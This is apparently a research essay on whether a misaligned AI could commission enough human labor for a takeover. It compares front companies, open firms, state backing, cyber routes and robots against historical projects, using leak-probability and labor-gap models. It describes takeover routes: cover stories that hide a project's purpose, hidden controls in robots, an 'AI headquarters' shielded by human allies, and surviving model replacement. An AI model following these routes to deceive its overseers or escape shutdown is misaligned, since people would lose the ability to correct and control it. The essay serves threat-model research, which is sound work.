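In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes devised a formula for the chance that a group will expose its own secret. He used it to argue against claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that everyone in the group tries to keep the secret, that each person has the same small chance each year of revealing it, deliberately or accidentally, and that one leak is enough to expose everything.

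If p is one person's chance of leaking in a year, the chance that this person keeps the secret is 1 − p. The chance that all N people keep it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average rate of leaks. Using the standard mathematics of rare, independent events, he gives the chance of exposure within t years as

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

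He estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. Solving the formula for p then gives a minimum value:

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

| Scandal | People | Years to exposure | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
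| Misleading forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Grimes used the lowest value, about one leak per 245,000 people per year, to favor the conspirators. The FBI value is 60 times higher. The two constants give very different chances of exposure:

| People who know | Constant | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | low | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 100 | high | 2.4% | 11% | 22% |
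| 1,000 | low | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |
| 1,000 | high | 20% | 66% | 89% |
| 100,000 | low | 29% | 81% | 97% |
| 100,000 | high | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

About 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure under the low constant, but only 42 could under the high one. For the 4,000 people who worked on the Glomar Explorer, the chance of exposure over five years is 8% with the low constant and 96% with the high one. That range is too wide for a buyer to judge whether a project of that size is safe.

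Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, later fixed the formula for groups whose size varies over time, but didn't change the version used here, for groups of constant size. The formula still uses the chance of at least one leak in a year where it should use the average number of leaks. That chance can't exceed 1, although the average can, so the formula caps the risk in the first year at 63%, even if the whole world knows the secret.

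The time unit therefore affects the result for very large groups. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, worked in weeks with almost the same constant. He found that a cover-up involving 2.1 million telecom workers would have a 50% chance of exposure after five weeks, whereas the yearly formula gives 36 weeks. For 100,000 people over five years, using weeks would raise the chance of exposure from 81% to about 87%. For 1,000 people or fewer, the difference is negligible.

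### What the critics say

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), objects mainly to the evidence for the constant. He points out that all three cases are secrets that came out. Nobody can list the secrets that never did, so the sample may exaggerate how often people leak. Three cases are also very few, and they have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results openly in medical journals.

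Hagen's other main objection is that Grimes counted everyone at an institution instead of only the conspirators. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the agency's entire staff, and most of them probably didn't know about the program. Counting them all makes leaks look too rare. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a value of p 100 times higher. The two errors bias p in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which is larger.

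Grimes acknowledges both problems. He argues that p is probably higher than his estimate, because he chose the largest plausible groups and because even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. He also accepts that N should include only people who know enough about the deception. But for the moon landings, he counts all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965. Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been enough to fake the landings.

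A project can also succeed despite being exposed, because the secret may only have to last until the work is finished, and people may not believe a leak. A front company that needs two years of secrecy can succeed even if it is exposed in its tenth year. The philosopher Ryan Ross argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the difficulty of keeping secrets can't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. A few people who know an AI's purpose could be such a group if the AI could hire everyone else without telling them that purpose.

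The low constant looks too optimistic about secrecy in the AI case, for two reasons. First, most of the people in the three scandals worked for a government and risked their careers, or even prison, by speaking out, while someone who reported a dangerous AI would be more likely to receive praise. Second, the formula covers only leaks from inside, not discovery through banks, inspectors, rivals or satellites. If outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a project each year, they have a 41% chance of discovering it within five years, however loyal the workers are.

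### Why unwitting workers fit badly

Grimes's formula assumes that everyone involved knows the secret and tries to keep it, but unwitting workers do neither. A builder who thinks he is working on a warehouse will happily describe it to his family, and thousands of such conversations may do no harm. The danger is that one listener notices details that don't fit the cover story.

The formula's estimate for the Manhattan Project depends heavily on who is counted. With the low constant and the peak workforce of 125,310, the chance of exposure over three years is 70%. If only 1,000 people knew the purpose, a number used here only as an illustration, the chance is 1.2%. Neither result describes what happened, since Soviet spies learned a great deal while the public learned the purpose only when the government announced it.

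Unwitting workers can't count as zero either, because they might discover the secret. The philosopher M Dentith, in a criticism that Hagen discusses, argues that the three people who exposed the scandals Grimes used were outsiders to the conspiracies who discovered them through their work. Hagen replies that they were still insiders at the institutions involved. An employee of a front company who starts to wonder about its accounts would be in much the same position.

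One rough way to include such people is to estimate how many will work out the truth:

effective N = people who know + unwitting workers × share who work it out

For example, suppose a front company has 1,000 workers, 10 of whom know its purpose. If 1% of the others work it out, about 20 people know. With the high constant, the chance that one of them exposes the project within five years is 2.4%, compared with 66% if all 1,000 knew. A good cover story therefore lowers the risk of exposure far more than a small reduction in staff does.

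This adjustment still assumes that workers leak independently, but unwitting workers see the same things and talk to one another, so a strange delivery that makes one of them suspicious may make 50 suspicious on the same day. The share who work out the truth could stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly, and a constant taken from past scandals can't be used to predict when.

### A large illegal workforce in plain sight

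An illegal employer can also survive without secrecy. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, *Science*, 2023) estimates that Mexico's cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members in 2022, which made them one of the country's largest employers. If every member worked full time, they would supply 320 to 370 million person-hours a year, more than half the labor of the entire Manhattan Project.

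The estimate comes from a mathematical model, since nobody can count cartel members directly. The model uses a decade of data on homicides, missing people and imprisonment, along with information about which cartels fight or cooperate, to calculate how much recruitment would explain the pattern. The result depends on the model's assumptions and on who counts as a member, so it is more useful as an order of magnitude than as a headcount.

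The cartels had to recruit 350 to 370 people a week to replace their losses. That is about 19,000 a year, or 11% of their membership. Even with the lower of Grimes's constants, a group that large would almost certainly be exposed within ten years. Everyone does know that the cartels exist, but they have kept growing.

Cartels can do this because they replace members faster than the Mexican state has been able to arrest or kill them. They also have weapons, local leaders and income from a trade with steady demand. A hidden AI would lack most of these. If it had them, it would already be a powerful organization, and whether it could secretly hire enough people would matter much less.

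The workforce is also divided among many rival groups, and most of its labor goes into activities such as trafficking, extortion and fighting. This workforce is poor evidence that anyone could illegally hire 100,000 electricians and engineers for a single project. A cartel can lose a few hundred members and continue in the next town, but police could stop the construction of a plant by closing a single site.

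### Three kinds of buyer

How much labor an AI can commission depends on how it appears to the people it pays. The ranges below cover three years of buying and are judgments based on the budget formula and the observed cases, not statistical intervals.

| Buyer | Total budget, half spent on labor | Person-years over three years | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous customer buying piecework online | $70,000 to $7 million | 1 to 100 | 2,000 to 200,000 |
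| Front company with a plausible business | $20 million to $1 billion | 100 to 5,000 | 200,000 to 10 million |
| Firm operating openly | $1 billion to $10 billion | 5,000 to 140,000 | 10 million to 280 million |

An AI buying piecework would be limited more by finding people willing to do the job than by money. The low end of the estimated range is roughly the amount of labor AI systems have obtained so far, and the high end is several times what the North Korean laptop hosts supplied. An AI with a good reputation as a customer might exceed the high end on a large freelance site. But most of the work would be short, separate tasks, and the amount of skilled physical work it could buy would probably be near the low end.

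The front company's range uses the skilled construction rate. At the top of the range, the company would employ about 1,600 people on average and, with normal turnover, hire about 4,800 over the three years. The Glomar Explorer project shows that a front can buy this much labor, though that front had the CIA's backing. If someone who signed contracts for an AI's front company went to the police in the first year, the project would get only a fraction of the labor it budgeted for. The lower half of the range seems more realistic for an AI that starts without an existing company or a trusted human partner.

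The low end of the open firm's range assumes $1 billion spent at the skilled rate, and the high end assumes $10 billion spent at the low-wage rate. If the firm hired only skilled workers, $10 billion would buy about 49,000 person-years. Even the high end of the range is well within what large companies manage. TSMC's 83,000 employees supply about 250,000 person-years in three years. An open firm doesn't have to hide its workforce, and it can advertise, borrow money and sue a contractor who doesn't finish the job.

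A firm's labor is covert only if the firm hides what the work is for, or that an AI is making the decisions. Its directors, lenders and auditors are best placed to find out, and they have a right to ask where the money goes. An AI that runs such a firm can commission all this labor only as long as these people accept its answers.

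## The size of the gap, case by case

The table below compares the labor each project took with what the three kinds of buyer could commission in three years. Where an estimate is a range, the gap uses its middle on a logarithmic scale. For the buyers, that is about 10 person-years for piecework, 700 for a front company and 26,000 for an open firm. A gigawatt data center takes 5,000 person-years on site, for example, so for a front company

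gap = log10(5,000 / 700) ≈ 0.9

| Case | Person-hours | Peak headcount | Scarcest skill | Calendar time | Gap: piecework | Gap: front company | Gap: open firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 600 million | 125,310 | scientists, skilled trades | 3 years | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Chip fab, developing its own machines | 150 to 640 million | thousands of engineers | optics and lithography | 11 to 18 years | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
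| Chip fab, buying its machines | 30 to 40 million | 7,000 to 9,500 | process engineering | 20 to 43 months | 3.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| South Africa's bombs | 12 to 20 million | about 500, plus builders | nuclear engineering | 8 years to first device | 2.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Project Azorian | 8 to 24 million | 4,000 in total | marine engineering | 5 years | 2.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gigawatt data center | 10 million | 3,800 | electricians | 2 years | 2.7 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
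| Aum Shinrikyo | 0.5 to 2 million | 50 to 200 (assumed) | laboratory practice | 5 years | 1.7 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Operation Spiderweb | 0.2 to 0.7 million | 170 to 320 (assumed) | trusted helpers in Russia | 18 months | 1.3 | −0.6 | −2.1 |

An AI buying piecework falls short of the labor needed in every case, by a factor of about 20 for Spiderweb and 30,000 for the Manhattan Project. A front company could supply enough hours for the two smallest projects, but only roughly a tenth of the hours for Azorian, South Africa's bombs or a data center, and less than 1/400 of those for the Manhattan Project. An open firm could supply enough for everything except the Manhattan Project and a fab built without being able to buy the machines.

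The small projects achieved the least. A front company could staff only two of the projects in the table, and neither was decisive. The Manhattan Project, the best candidate for a decisive project, has the largest gap.

Azorian is a useful check on these numbers because the CIA did buy that much labor through a front. The gap of 1.0 therefore roughly measures what the agency's money, connections and extra two years added to an ordinary front company, and doesn't mean that such a purchase is impossible.

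### What moves the gap most

The size of the gap depends most on the choice of buyer. Replacing piecework with an open firm narrows every gap by 3.4 orders of magnitude, far more than any plausible correction to the labor estimates would.

| Change in assumption | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| An open firm replaces a front company | −1.6 |
| The front company is at the top or bottom of its range | about 0.85 either way |
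| Labor gets 1% of the budget instead of half | +1.7 |
| A data center's owner has to supply the labor in its equipment | +1.1 to +1.4 |
| The buyer has 18 years instead of three | −0.8 |
| The project takes half or twice the estimated labor | 0.3 either way |
| An AI does a fifth of the hours | −0.1 |

A front company at the top of its range could commission 5,000 person-years, which equals the on-site labor a data center takes. But that figure assumes that half of the budget pays for labor, and labor is only about 1% of a data center's cost. At that share, even an open firm with $10 billion would have only a fifth of the money it needs, although the first table shows it with about five times the necessary hours. A fab has the same problem, since it costs more than $20 billion.

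Extra time narrows the gap but raises the risk of discovery. South Africa spent 18 years on its weapons program. A front company that bought labor at the same rate for that long would have six times as much as after three years, and its gap for South Africa's bombs would fall from 1.0 to 0.3. But if outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the company each year, its chance of remaining undiscovered falls from 73% over three years to 15% over 18.

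### When hours, skills and time disagree

The next table gives separate gaps for hours, scarce people and time. It uses two guesses: that an AI could recruit 20 people who know a project's purpose, and that an outsider could hire 100 specialists like the 1,000 TSMC brought to Arizona. The time gap compares each project's calendar time with three years.

| Project and buyer | Hours | Scarce people | Time |
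|---|---|---|---|
| Fab with purchased machines, open firm | −0.2 | 1.0 (100 of 1,000 specialists) | 0.0 |
| South Africa's bombs, front company | 1.0 | 1.3 (20 of 400 direct workers) | 0.4 |
| Project Azorian, front company | 1.0 | 1.7 (20 of 1,000 who knew) | 0.2 |
| Operation Spiderweb, front company | −0.6 | 1.0 (20 of about 200 who knew) | −0.3 |

A front company could buy almost four times as many hours of labor as Spiderweb took. But nearly everyone who worked on Spiderweb had to know what it was for, and on these assumptions the company could find only a tenth of those people. An open firm would face a similar shortage with the fab, because it would have enough builders but too few process engineers.

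In all four rows, the largest gap is in scarce people. This result depends heavily on the assumption that an AI could recruit 20 helpers. If it could recruit 200, Spiderweb's gap would disappear and Azorian's would fall to 0.7. No one has measured how many people would knowingly work for an AI on something illegal, and this number matters more than a better estimate of total hours.

Time is harder to obtain than either. The fab's time gap is zero only if ASML sells it machines. Otherwise, China's experience suggests a wait of at least 11 years, which is a gap of 0.6. More builders would not reduce that gap.

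### If an AI does the thinking

An AI could do a project's research, design and planning without hiring anyone. If that work makes up a share s of the hours, the gap narrows by

saving = −log10(1 − s)

An AI that replaced the work done at Los Alamos would narrow the gap by at most 0.02 orders of magnitude, and one that replaced a fifth of a data center's labor hours would narrow it by at most 0.1. An AI would have to replace 90% of the hours to close a gap of 1.0, and 99.8% to close the front company's gap for the Manhattan Project.

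Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has made the best-known case that AIs without bodies could defeat humanity through numbers, even if each were no smarter than a person. He imagines that around 2036 a company trains an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computers used for training could then run

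10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 copy-seconds ≈ 300 million copy-years

That would be several hundred million copies running for about a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and make more copies.

If one copy-year replaces one person-year, this population could do a thousand times as many person-years of thinking as the Manhattan Project's entire workforce spent on work of all kinds, so the gap for thinking alone would be −3. The front company's gap of 2.6 would remain for physical work, which the copies can't do.

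The 2036 scenario has other difficulties. A company that suddenly gained a million digital employees would have to find tasks for them and keep them out of one another's way. Most inventions would still need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval. The training run's 10^30 calculations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. If the price halves every 2.5 to 4 years, they would cost roughly $160 billion to $740 billion in 2036, enough that a government might have to help pay. These difficulties don't refute Karnofsky, because a takeover might need far fewer copies than he describes.

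More thinking might also reduce the physical work, though Lee is skeptical. In a reply apparently written by him on his newsletter, Understanding AI, he accepts that a million fast AIs could design a rocket sooner than people could, but points out that someone still has to build and test it. A reader answered that engineers already get skyscrapers right the first time by using past data and simulations. That is a fair point about familiar products, but it is less persuasive for a new bomb or lithography machine, whose builders have had to learn by trial what their models left out. Near the end, the Manhattan Project and South Africa's program were also waiting mostly for material rather than ideas.

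An AI could make human workers more productive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, treats this as the first of three stages of rapid industrial growth. In this stage, workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AIs advise them as they work, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and in the third, very small machines build almost anything. The first stage needs no new hardware, so it could start soon after AIs become capable enough to direct the work.

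Forethought roughly estimates that AI direction could raise physical output tenfold across the whole economy. The same gain on a single project would narrow its gap by 1, enough to bring a data center's hours within a typical front company's reach. But the estimate includes a possible doubling from office workers moving to manual jobs, which wouldn't make any one project's crew more efficient. It also includes raising ordinary firms toward the level of the best, which are about three times as productive as the average, and builders of chip fabs are probably near that level already. The remaining difference, between average and excellent workers, is perhaps two to six times, which would narrow the gap by 0.3 to 0.8. Skilled crews are probably near the bottom of that range.

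### Hiring in the open

An AI could avoid the low limits on secret hiring by running a lawful company. In an Understanding AI reply to Karnofsky's argument, Lee imagined an even richer AI, with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and asked how it would build enough military equipment to overpower civilization.

Spending half of a trillion dollars on labor at the skilled rate would buy 4.9 million person-years, 16 times the labor of the Manhattan Project. Lee's objection is therefore about how people would respond to the project, not the number of hours. He expects local officials to ask what a large factory is for and to want to meet its chief executive before issuing a permit. He also expects workers with the right skills to be hard to recruit and to realize they were building killer robots. Some would tell the government, which would probably shut the factory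 down.

Lee also considers two ways around this. An AI building on a remote Pacific island would have to build ports and airports before its factories, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops scattered around the world could produce small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. He concludes that governments would stop any private builder long before it became a global threat, although he admits a smarter AI might think of something he hasn't.

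His argument is convincing for a factory whose product is obviously a weapon, but weaker when the product has an ordinary use. Cold Takes suggests that people could build large numbers of robots without knowing that AIs had left themselves a hidden way to take control. Much like the welders who built the Glomar Explorer, the workers could know what they were making, and even tell their neighbors, without knowing the secret.

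A lawful company would still have to compete to sell its robots, and customers and regulators could inspect the software. The labor hours would be affordable, but the plan would depend on nobody finding the hidden controls in millions of machines.

### Taking over what companies build

An AI might not need to commission any construction, because it could gain control of data centers that companies had hired people to build. OpenAI's Stargate plan averages more than $130 billion a year, and the industry spends hundreds of billions a year on data centers. Stargate's planned 7 gigawatts will take about 35,000 person-years of on-site labor.

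Karnofsky thinks people will probably do most of this work for the AIs, because it is profitable. In his default case, companies run huge numbers of AIs and let them take part in business decisions and perhaps operate vehicles and military drones. The AIs behave well apart from scattered incidents, and wait until they can act together. They would eventually need what he calls an "AI headquarters," a place where people could not switch them off. Human allies could own it on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognize. It might also become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

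This scenario could fail if the owners noticed, if they could still shut the AIs down, or if the AIs didn't cooperate with one another. The labor figures for construction don't count against it.

Labor does matter afterward, because data centers need electricity, repairs and new chips. Cotra and Lee discuss how long AIs will depend on people for these things. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees.

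If the number of workers needed is 10 million, an open firm that can employ about 8,700 people at a time falls short by 3.1 orders of magnitude. But an AI would not have to recruit these workers, because they already have jobs at mines, power plants and chip factories. They would keep going to work as long as they were paid and had no reason to refuse, so the AI is constrained mainly by their ability to refuse.

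That constraint weakens as the number of people needed falls. Cotra wants researchers to track this number because the threat changes once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people. At that point, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. A front company at the top of its range could employ about 1,700 people, enough to meet a requirement of 1,000.

A takeover might not require self-sufficiency, which is a demanding standard. Cotra connects it mainly with human extinction, since AIs that killed everyone would have no people left to keep their machines running. An AI that wanted to rule people could keep depending on them, though Lee hopes they would not put up with taking its orders through earpieces.

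### Winning over a state

A government could close even the largest labor gap. If a country with 10 million workers assigned 1% of them to one project for three years, they would supply 300,000 person-years, as much as the Manhattan Project. The government could also issue its own permits, protect the site and order its employees to keep quiet.

Karnofsky mentions that AIs could make a deal with a government to defend some territory. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which an AI first gains power in one country by manipulating some people and cooperating with others, perhaps as the adviser to a politician who wins an election. The AI then builds a large robotic infrastructure there before it attacks anyone else.

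A government might also protect an AI for its own reasons. If states see advanced AI as a military necessity, they may put their research in guarded sites with separate power supplies, staffed by people who worry more about foreign rivals than about the AI. Such a site could become the kind of headquarters Karnofsky describes, without the AI having to persuade anyone to build it.

The choice of country would matter. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth and could overtake the country that led in AI. But an authoritarian ruler also has security services that look for rivals, and might treat an influential AI as one.

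An AI with a state's cooperation would have the labor it needs, but winning that cooperation is a harder, political problem. Officials who accept its help can still keep the resulting weapons and switch the AI off. Other governments would also be watching, as they watched South Africa. None of the cases in the table shows whether an AI could win over a government, so the labor comparison does not rule out that possibility.

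### Routes that need little labor

Attacks on computer systems could take almost no hired labor, so any buyer could hire enough. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might infiltrate systems worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. North Korea's theft of about $1.5 billion from Bybit shows how much a cyber operation can yield without a construction workforce.

Such operations could also redirect people who already have jobs. A reader of Understanding AI gave the example of an AI that infects an Amazon warehouse's software. The workers would pack whatever the software listed, as they do every day, without knowing that anything had changed. The reader added that phone calls with faked voices could persuade the recipients to unpack and assemble what arrived.

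Lee found the example interesting but could not see how traffic jams and consumer drones would lead to control of the world. He agreed that an AI already in charge of weapons and essential infrastructure would be dangerous, and thought the best protection was to avoid giving it that control.

Destroying equipment is easier than gaining lasting control. An attack that shut down power grids could also shut down the AI's own servers, and the AI would need people to restart them. If the AI kept the grids running and threatened to shut them down, it would need a way to survive while people disconnected its servers. Cyber operations therefore avoid the hiring problem, but the AI may still depend on workers.

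If an AI needed only a couple of laboratory assistants, as has been suggested, three years of their work would come to six person-years, which even a piecework buyer could afford. But Aum Shinrikyo's biological program failed with far more people and money, which suggests that labor hours are the wrong way to judge such a plan. An AI might supply some of the practical skill the group lacked, but counting labor can't show how much.

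### Waiting for robots

An AI could also wait until robots do most physical work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks an AI that could do the work people do at a competitive cost could also operate robots. He assumes a price of $30,000 for a robot that works around the clock.

If a robot worked as well as a person for 6,000 hours a year, about 33,000 robots could do the Manhattan Project's 600 million hours of labor in three years. At Binder's price they would cost $1 billion, the top of the front company's budget. This would almost close the labor gap and remove most of the risk that workers would talk.

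Today's robots can't do this work, and there are too few of them. Forethought estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, so a buyer of 33,000 would have stood out. Such a buyer could hide among other customers more easily once factories made millions of robots.

Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how quickly that could happen. He calculates that if robots did all the work and almost all output went into further growth, physical production would double about once a year. Today the economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, partly because there would be no one to staff new factories.

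The change would start slowly. Even after suitable AI arrived, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. At first, factories would probably hire more people because robots and the machines that make them would be scarce.

A few tasks that only people can do would not necessarily stop the growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. For a single project, the same proportion would narrow the labor gap by a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. But if those tasks require scarce skills, the project could still fail for lack of a few specialists.

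Cotra and Lee disagree most about when AI will become self-sufficient. She thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra believes the main obstacle is poor robot brains, which AI progress could fix. Lee also doubts the robots' bodies. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and a robot that needs repairs every week may cost more than the worker it replaces. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

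Lee's caution comes partly from delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he wrote about them six years earlier but are still not everywhere. This is good evidence that deployment can be slow when profits are small. It is weaker evidence about robots that could build chip factories, because customers already want more chips than existing plants can make.

Waiting has drawbacks for the AI too. Companies regularly replace their models, so the AI would need to survive replacement or rely on its successors to share its aims. If the chance of discovery or replacement were 10% a year, it would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years. The robots would also belong to companies and governments, so the AI would still have to take control of them.
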